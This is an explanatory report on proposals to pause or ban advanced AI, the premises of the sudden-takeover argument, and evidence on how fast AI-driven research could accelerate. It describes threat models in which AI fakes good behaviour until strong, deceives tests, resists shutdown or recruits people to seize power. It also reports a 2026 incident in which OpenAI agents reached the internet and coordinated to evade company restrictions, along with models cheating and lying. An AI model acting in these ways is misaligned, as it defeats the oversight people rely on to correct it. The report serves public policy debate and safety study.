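# Sudden-takeover beliefs behind proposals to pause, cap or ban advanced AI

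## What is being proposed and the terms needed to follow it

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed that the world stop building more powerful artificial intelligence, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Some want to stop the training of the largest AI models. Others want to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Their reasons vary, but many fear that such a system could quickly overpower humanity and that nobody could undo the result. In this report, "halt" means any of these measures.

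The public campaign began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute later released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, went further and drafted an agreement between states, which its *Summary* outlines article by article. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the campaign group ControlAI's draft of the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought to the UK parliament. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar issued *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the American bill.

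| Date | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter, Future of Life Institute | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 2023 onwards | PauseAI, an international protest group | Halt the training of the most powerful general AI until developers can build it safely and under democratic control |
| November 2023 | Draft treaty for a global compute cap | Ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computing |
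| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| November 2025 | Draft agreement, MIRI | Ban large training runs and some AI research, starting with the US and China |
| September 2026 | UK bill, ControlAI | Make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK |
| September 2026 | US bill, Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator has rules in place |

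### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the 2023 letter used as its limit, was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

To build an advanced AI system, developers first buy or rent thousands of AI chips and link them in a data centre so that they work together on one job. The supply of these chips depends on a few companies. MIRI points out that NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines TSMC needs.

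The developer carries out a training run on these chips. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, the model predicts the next fragment of a word (a token), and the software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate, program and answer questions. Developers don't put these abilities in by hand, so they learn what a model can do mainly by testing it once it exists.

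All this shifting is arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. For language models of standard design a simple rule gives the total for a run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Two of the six operations produce the guess (a multiplication and an addition for each parameter), and roughly four work out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training it therefore took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

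FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, one H100 would take more than 300 years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand of them would take 12 days at peak speed, but more like a month in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

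The main training run, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further, a stage called post-training, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, and problems with checkable solutions, where the software strengthens whatever led to a correct attempt. Post-training was once a small addition, but it has grown a great deal since 2024 because long practice on mathematics and programming problems brought large gains. MIRI's researchers proposed a separate limit for it, one-tenth of their limit on training as a whole.

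### Why people propose to limit training size

The ban in MIRI's draft begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is between the totals for GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times GPT-3's total. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

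Training size became the obvious thing to regulate for three practical reasons. First, it helps predict capability. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and computing power, and a larger run has been a fairly good sign of a more capable model ever since. Second, a developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it, but can only learn the finished model's abilities by testing it. Third, a very large run needs a building full of scarce chips, which inspectors can find and count. MIRI's researchers base their design on this last point. They would control the hardware because they consider software much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

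The 2023 letter set its limit by naming a model, not a FLOP figure. It quoted OpenAI's remark that leading developers might one day need to agree on how fast "compute", the computing power used for new models, should grow. The draft treaty that November introduced a numerical limit, or compute cap, and its main provision was a worldwide ban above an agreed threshold. Lawmakers have also used compute thresholds in ordinary regulation, for milder purposes. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is treated by default as a possible source of systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties but does not ban the model.

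People on every side of the debate accept that FLOP is an imperfect measure of capability, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body could therefore revise the thresholds, and states would restrict research into more efficient training. The two bills of 2026 put capability first. ControlAI's text would require ministers to track who uses large amounts of compute in Britain, but it sets no limit on FLOP, and its offences concern what a system can do and what its makers are trying to achieve.

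### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans on all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would perform far better. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) makes the usual distinction that AGI would equal human reasoning and superintelligence would surpass AGI. The background note to the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets the threshold for superintelligence at significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

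Legal texts do not all follow this usage. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, a system counts as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI, or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general level. ControlAI's test does not compare AI with human thinking. It is whether a system could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A program with overwhelming skill at hacking and little else might meet that test but fall far short of the one in the 2025 statement.

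Both bills also restrict precursors, which are capabilities, resources or lines of research that lead towards superintelligence. The most commonly mentioned precursor is the automation of AI research. If AI systems did the work of improving AI systems, each generation might speed up the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the rapid progress that could result is called an intelligence explosion. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

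Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. Reporters also use the phrase for much smaller events. In July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The company lost control of those programs for a time, but afterwards people could still investigate, read the agents' messages and argue over new laws. Advocates of a halt mean a loss of control after which people could do none of these things.

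Such a loss could come through a sudden takeover, in which AI systems permanently overpower humanity faster than institutions can respond. In the usual scenario, an AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, and is skilled enough at hacking, persuasion or weapons design to defeat any resistance. Sobel described a similar scenario to British MPs when he introduced his bill. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by Pinsent Masons, he spoke of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could take over critical infrastructure.

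An AI takeover could also happen slowly, without an attack. Firms might hand more decisions to AI systems because their rivals do, governments might come to depend on those systems for administration and defence, and most people's work might lose its economic value. Each step could seem sensible to the people taking it. Eventually, people might hold formal authority over systems that they could neither understand nor switch off without serious disruption. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment as concerns, along with human extinction.

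"Sudden takeover" here means a loss of control that is both fast and permanent. A loss of control could also be slow but permanent, or fast but reversible, for instance if people shut down data centres in time.

### Pauses and prohibitions

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt. The standard example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months, by agreement among the companies if possible and by government order if not. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute explained that the pause would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market.

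A prohibition has no end date, though it may include conditions for lifting it. One signatory of the 2025 statement stressed in Asia Times that it was a call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause like the one sought in 2023. The ban could still be lifted with broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support.

A pause and a ban may both end with an event instead of a date. They differ in whether people expect development to resume. The American bill contains one of each. Its pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal department had written safety rules, which is slow but ordinary government work, and development would then resume under supervision. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A compute cap can be either kind, depending on whether the threshold is due to rise or expire.

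### Where things stand in December 2026

No halt is in force anywhere, and companies continue to release new frontier models. Legislators have introduced bans in the British Parliament and the US Congress, but neither is law. Sobel presented his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government opposes the bill, and Pinsent Masons note that Ten Minute Rule bills very rarely become law. The firm also thought the American bill unlikely to get far against the Trump administration and a Republican majority in Congress. That bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the present Congress in January 2027. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny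 bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). On 2 December the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits on frontier AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop its successor.

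## The argument from rapid takeover to a global halt

The best-known argument for a worldwide halt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he listed his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone if developers stay on their present course. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He had refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's recent letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

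Much of the reasoning is older than the proposals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first AI to go well beyond human ability might gain enough of a lead to dominate the world, and that its goals would not match ours by default. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves its aims, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom recommended developing protective technologies before dangerous ones and solving the problem of control before such an AI is built, rather than having governments stop AI. Arguing from his concerns to a halt requires further premises about rivals, enforcement and time.

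In full, the argument has eight premises:

1. Reach: developers can build AI able to overpower humanity with methods they already have or will have soon.
2. Misalignment premise: nobody will know how to make such AI safe by the time somebody can build it.
3. Speed: AI will go from manageable to overpowering faster than institutions can react.
4. No recovery: the first serious failure is final.
5. Hidden threshold: nobody can say in advance which training run will cross into danger.
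6. Race: no developer or country will stop alone, and a dangerous system built anywhere endangers everyone.
7. Enforceability: governments can check and enforce a halt well enough for it to hold.
8. Useful delay: the time gained by a halt lowers the eventual risk.

### Why proponents expect a dangerous system

The case for Reach starts from recent progress. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI went in five years from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI writes that it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. Yudkowsky also sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. He cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's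 game-playing program, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

Reach also requires that such an AI could win. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with an internet connection could get people to do its physical work by paying or tricking them, and he imagines it ordering custom proteins by email as a first step towards microscopic machines. Nobody has built machines like that, but he and Soares don't rely on this route. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare the problem to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. They add that even an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius would have large advantages, because it could copy itself at once, think faster and work without rest. The chess comparison is weaker than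 it looks, because chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, whereas an AI planning a takeover would lack information, need equipment and have to wait for experiments to finish.

The misalignment premise comes from how training works. Developers reward good outputs and never write an AI's goals directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who found energy-rich food. People ended up with a taste for sweetness, and once they had the technology they made sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. An AI might likewise learn some odd preference that fits human wishes during training and departs from them once it has more power. It could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land. Almost any goal is also easier to reach if nobody can switch the AI off. MIRI's researchers tried and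 failed to find a formal design for an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to cause the shutdown.

Scher and colleagues add evidence from current models. Users can still trick the models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie despite their developers' best efforts. This shows that developers cannot fully control behaviour, but not that models hold hidden long-term aims. A reviewer for The Argument, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, noted that Yudkowsky and Soares depend on, but barely defend, the assumption that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own.

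### Why they expect no second chance

Bostrom had a simple way of thinking about Speed:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving further

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, an intelligence explosion follows unless further improvement becomes harder just as quickly. He called a rise to superintelligence fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months or years. Scher and colleagues expect it to take months or a few years once AI can do AI research. That could still be too fast for governments to respond. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to entry into force.

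Yudkowsky puts most weight on No recovery. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI capable of killing everyone runs. He thinks that with unlimited retries, scientists would find out what works within a hundred years. Yudkowsky and Soares later described this as a gap between Before, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried and so must never try. They compare the problem to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. The test tells you little, because the townspeople can still throw him out and Bob knows it.

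A slow transition does not remove the gap, because even an AI that improves gradually will one day have a real chance of winning for the first time. Much of the argument would therefore hold without Speed, though people dispute how much danger would remain. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's position, judged that three years of work with near-human AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about three times less likely.

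Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing, since nobody can calculate beforehand what a given system will be able to do. Deception would make the threshold harder to notice. If an AI can work out that looking harmless is useful, its good behaviour in tests is no longer evidence that it is harmless. Yudkowsky guesses that this ability would appear about midway through the unknown list of superintelligence's alignment problems, in which case about half of them would first show up after the AI could hide them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published online, would have states promise to avoid superintelligence and anything that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

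Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that smaller accidents would alert people in time, as they explain in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause and fix it. When a chatbot misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, but can't say what went wrong inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that any visible disaster would come from a fairly weak AI, so people would draw the wrong lesson, perhaps that criminals should have less access to AI or that AI should be smarter. In August 2025, they described the world's reaction to the warnings so far as a shrug. The OpenAI breach of July 2026 drew a stronger response, and Sanders's office cited it when announcing the American bill.

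### Why they want everyone to stop

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that within about two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Yudkowsky doesn't expect researchers to stop on their own either. He says many of them fear a catastrophe but carry on because they think others will build the system anyway. According to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, company founders are also hard to persuade, because the industry selects for optimists and a person who could be talked out of building superintelligence wouldn't be running an AI company.

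In 2022 Yudkowsky accepted Race but not Enforceability. Chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better methods, so he thought restraint by the big developers would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. He concluded instead that someone would have to align a powerful AGI and use it for a "pivotal" act that stopped everyone else from building one. His example was destroying all the world's AI chips, which he gave to show how much power the act would take, not as a recommendation.

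In TIME, Yudkowsky asked governments to halt advanced AI development. They should track every AI chip sold, shut down the large clusters, and lower the cap on training compute over the years as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the allies should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He later explained that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, but meant that the allies should go ahead even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also admitted that he did not expect governments to adopt his plan. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about the technical side of enforcement. They believe their inspection system would work if states adopted it now, but warn that new methods of building AI could defeat it.

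Proponents of a halt give less attention to the premise that delay would be useful than to their other premises. AI took more than sixty years to reach GPT-4, and Yudkowsky suggested in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He thinks it can be done, and writes in *AGI Ruin* that with a textbook from a century ahead we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he also writes there that the field of AI safety cannot tell real progress from apparent progress, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. On his view, thirty years of such work would be worth little, so a halt helps only if better research goes on during it. The online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest making humans smarter as one way to get better research, and concede that monitoring can't last forever.

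### How the premises lead to a halt

Air safety shows how regulation normally works. After a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules for all other planes. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this process with keeping fatal accidents in American aviation below one per twenty million flight hours. The process depends on people surviving the accident, understanding it, and having time to act before the next one.

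Reach and the misalignment premise imply that if development continues, somebody will build an AI that could overpower humanity and would have reason to. If there is no recovery, nobody can learn from that AI's first serious failure. Developers could try to learn from weaker systems, but Speed leaves them little time, and the lessons may not apply to an AI strong enough to take over. They could also plan to stop just short of the danger, but if the threshold is hidden, they wouldn't know when they were close. So the safe course is to stop early, while AI is clearly too weak to be dangerous.

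The premises so far imply only what a single careful developer should do. The Race premise extends that conclusion to everyone, since the danger is the same whoever builds the system. The argument also needs Enforceability, that a general halt would work, and Useful delay, that it would leave people better off than when it began.

Every premise supports a particular step, so the conclusion changes in a different way depending on which one is false.

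| False premise | What goes wrong in the argument | What would make more sense |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | There is no overpowering AI to prevent yet | Regulate the harms of existing AI |
| Misalignment premise | Powerful AI does what its makers intend | Worry about who controls it |
| Speed | Institutions have time to see trouble and respond | Tighten rules as AI improves, with a halt in reserve |
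| No recovery | People survive the first serious failure and can learn from it | Investigate accidents and change the rules |
| Hidden threshold | Developers can see the danger line coming | Set a cap just below it |
| Race | Restraint by the leading developer or country is enough | National laws or company commitments |
| Enforceability | Cautious developers stop and the others continue | Keep safety-minded developers ahead, or attempt a pivotal act |
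| Useful delay | The same danger returns when the halt ends | Never lift the halt, or don't start it |

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third bears on Speed, the subject of Yudkowsky's best-known disagreement with another researcher who takes misalignment seriously.

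### Christiano's slower picture

Paul Christiano led alignment work on language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argued that before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which will already be very useful and have changed the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had, and it would be hard to miss.

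His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways things could still go wrong. In one, people train AI on things they can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they actually want. In the other, some AI systems learn to seek influence, behave well while that helps them gain it, and spread through the economy. Eventually a war or some other shock sets off many failures at once, and humans can't regain control. This ending could be sudden and permanent, but there would be plenty of smaller failures in the years before it.

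With those years available, gradual rules look reasonable. Regulators could require tests at one level of capability, stronger security at the next, and proof of safety beyond that, revising each rule as failures came in. They could put off a halt until they needed one, and would have better evidence if they later asked other countries to join. Christiano followed this logic in 2023 when he supported company commitments that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities, as a step towards regulation. He also wrote that a world united on reducing the risk could do better with a long, global and enforced pause. But he thought the world was not united, and that such a pause seemed unlikely without clearer evidence of danger.

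In his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano said that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. Christiano could accept the first claim and reject the second. An alignment researcher argued similarly in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He said that companies release a long series of models, each slightly more capable and trusted with slightly more, and that a tendency to deceive would probably show in some of them before any could take over. If humanity failed, he expected it to have had "many shots and missed them all".

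Critics in that discussion answered that every earlier safety success would still come from models without a real chance of taking over. Developers might remove all the scheming they could detect and miss the one kind that appears only when a takeover could succeed. Another participant replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so new conditions don't by themselves make failure likely. The answer depends on whether the problems developers learn to fix in weaker models have the same causes as the problems that would matter in a stronger one.

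Even if they do, somebody has to act on the lessons. A participant in the same exchange complained that developers already see growing failures and patch them one by one without fixing the underlying problem. The case for gradual regulation also assumes that regulators will do better.

### Is a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable?

MIRI's treaty team also makes an argument for people who find Yudkowsky's certainty unconvincing. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They say that societies demand strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They conclude that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that the only acceptable response is to prevent superintelligence until it is safe.

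The evidence for the 10% figure is weaker than it appears. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed humans at everything, so most gave a lower figure. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which people might survive. Not every such disaster would be an AI takeover, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also counts misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule among the catastrophic risks of AI.

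The nuclear comparison would hold even if the true figure were much lower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. With a little over ninety reactors, that allows roughly a 1% chance of such an accident somewhere in the country each year, or nearly 10% over a decade. But a damaged core need not kill anybody. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, and the benchmark for accidents that release a lot of radiation early is ten times stricter. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. No safety regulator would license a machine with that risk, and its makers would have to wait until they could show how to lower it. The comparison is a good argument for requiring developers to prove safety first.

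It does not show that a worldwide halt would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. A regulator who refuses to license a reactor can be fairly sure that nobody will secretly build it. With AI, the right comparison is between the risk without a halt and the risk that remains with one, which we can write as:

risk with a halt = h × r + (1 − h) × f + w

Here h is the chance that the halt holds until researchers have solved the problem, r is the risk when developers then go ahead, f is the risk if the halt collapses, and w is the added risk of a comparable disaster, such as nuclear war, from enforcing it. Suppose the risk without a halt is 10%. If h is 50%, r is 2%, f is 12% and w is 1%, the total risk with a halt is 8%, so the halt removes only a fifth of the risk. If w is 4% instead, the total is 11%, which is higher than the risk without a halt.

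These numbers are invented, but they show why the starting estimate matters so much. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. If r is then 10% and f is 90%, the same halt, with the same 4% from enforcement, cuts the risk from above 90% to 54%. A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made this point about airstrikes, arguing that risking nuclear war makes sense at Yudkowsky's odds of over 99% but not at the under 20% the reader thought most experts held. So people who accept the 10% argument need more confidence in Enforceability than MIRI does, and may reasonably want a gentler way to enforce the halt.

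The comparison also leaves out what people would lose by waiting. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up beneficial capabilities, burdens industry and financial markets, and creates some openings for authoritarian rule, although it would keep today's AI available. The largest possible loss is medical. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in a decade. If a safe superintelligence could prevent nearly all those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to almost as many deaths as a 10% chance of killing everyone now alive would on average. That is an extreme assumption, since new treatments take time to test and deliver, and under a more modest one the delay would lead to far fewer deaths. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, so people who give weight to future lives will accept a longer wait. But future generations could also lose from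 delay, because a safe superintelligence could help protect civilisation from other threats to its survival, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* acknowledges while favouring restraint.

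## Evidence on how fast a takeover could come and whether it could be reversed

The Speed and No recovery beliefs concern an AI that nobody has built, so all the evidence on them is indirect. Researchers have studied speed by modelling how quickly AI could improve itself and measuring how much AI research today's systems can do. The closest thing to a test of recovery was the OpenAI breach of July 2026.

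### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The best-known recent model comes from Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether an intelligence explosion could happen without new computer chips. Once AI could do all the work of human AI researchers, better algorithms would let the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, which would improve the algorithms again. As in Bostrom's account, the result depends on whether further improvement gets harder as quickly as the AI researchers multiply and improve.

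Eth and Davidson express this as one number, r:

r = number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort

Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power yields. Total research effort is all the work anyone has done on the software so far.

When AI researchers double software efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If r is exactly 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes as long as the last one. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the work required, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. In general, a doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

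Small differences in r greatly change how long a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) would take. The table shows the times if the first doubling took a month.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | About 2 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.9 times as long | About 6 months |
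| 3.6 | 0.6 times as long | About 2½ months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range that Forethought's researchers consider plausible, and 1.2 is in the middle. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based this range on past records of research effort and efficiency gains. They also assumed that automating all AI research would at first make software progress about eight times faster, with a range of two to 32 times. Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled about every eight months, so an eightfold speedup gives the one-month doubling at the start of the table.

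Their full model adds two limits that the table leaves out. Software can only get so efficient, and a thousand researchers working in parallel achieve less than a thousand times as much as one. With these limits, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. To illustrate a millionfold gain, they cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A company might go from 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, thinking 30 times faster than humans, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times faster. Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

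Even if the model is right, it gives Speed only qualified support. Three years of progress in one year would be too fast for a law like the EU's AI Act, but would leave time for an emergency order. It is also much slower than the takeoff in hours or days that Bostrom called fast. The model measures progress in years at the recent rate, and nobody knows how many such years separate a manageable AI from one that could overpower humanity.

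### Whether experiments would hold it back

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power as well as ideas. Suppose half the time on a project goes to thinking and programming, and half to waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming instant, the project would take half as long, and adding more AI researchers would not shorten it further. Training a new model from scratch also takes months.

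Eth and Davidson accept that both are obstacles but think there are ways round them. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the time spent waiting for them could shrink along with the time spent thinking. This holds if results from small experiments carry over to large models. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, their experiments grow as fast as the models do and the savings disappear.

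In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to try to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. It could do so easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, later described the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize" and called for experiments to settle it.

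OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles fall away. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its computing power also grew a lot over the same period, so the increase doesn't show how much AI agents contributed.

### How much AI research AI can do now

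Forethought's feedback loop reaches full strength only when AI can do all of AI research. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how close its own systems are to that point. By mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

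Agents' success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model. Agents also need more human help with longer tasks. Over the six months before the September edition, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

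Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and another doubling would bring it above 90%. The effect on the pace of research is smaller. Even if agents could do 46% of all research work instantly, and nobody had to check it, the other 54% would still take people as long as before, so research would go less than twice as fast. Forethought's researchers assume an eightfold speed-up when their explosion begins. Automation alone would produce that only if agents took over almost 90% of the work.

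Benchmarks suggest faster progress than company data do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the length of task a model can finish by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's measurements are becoming harder to make. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts built on METR's benchmark with data from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts predicted that agents could complete tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI's agents could manage, and 41 times longer than Google's could. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, which real research often lacks.

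Epoch AI tested whether a model could do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Its researchers chose a recent paper that two models had never seen. The paper introduced a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and the job of inventing a method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers then compared the gain from each model's method with the gain from the paper's human-designed method.

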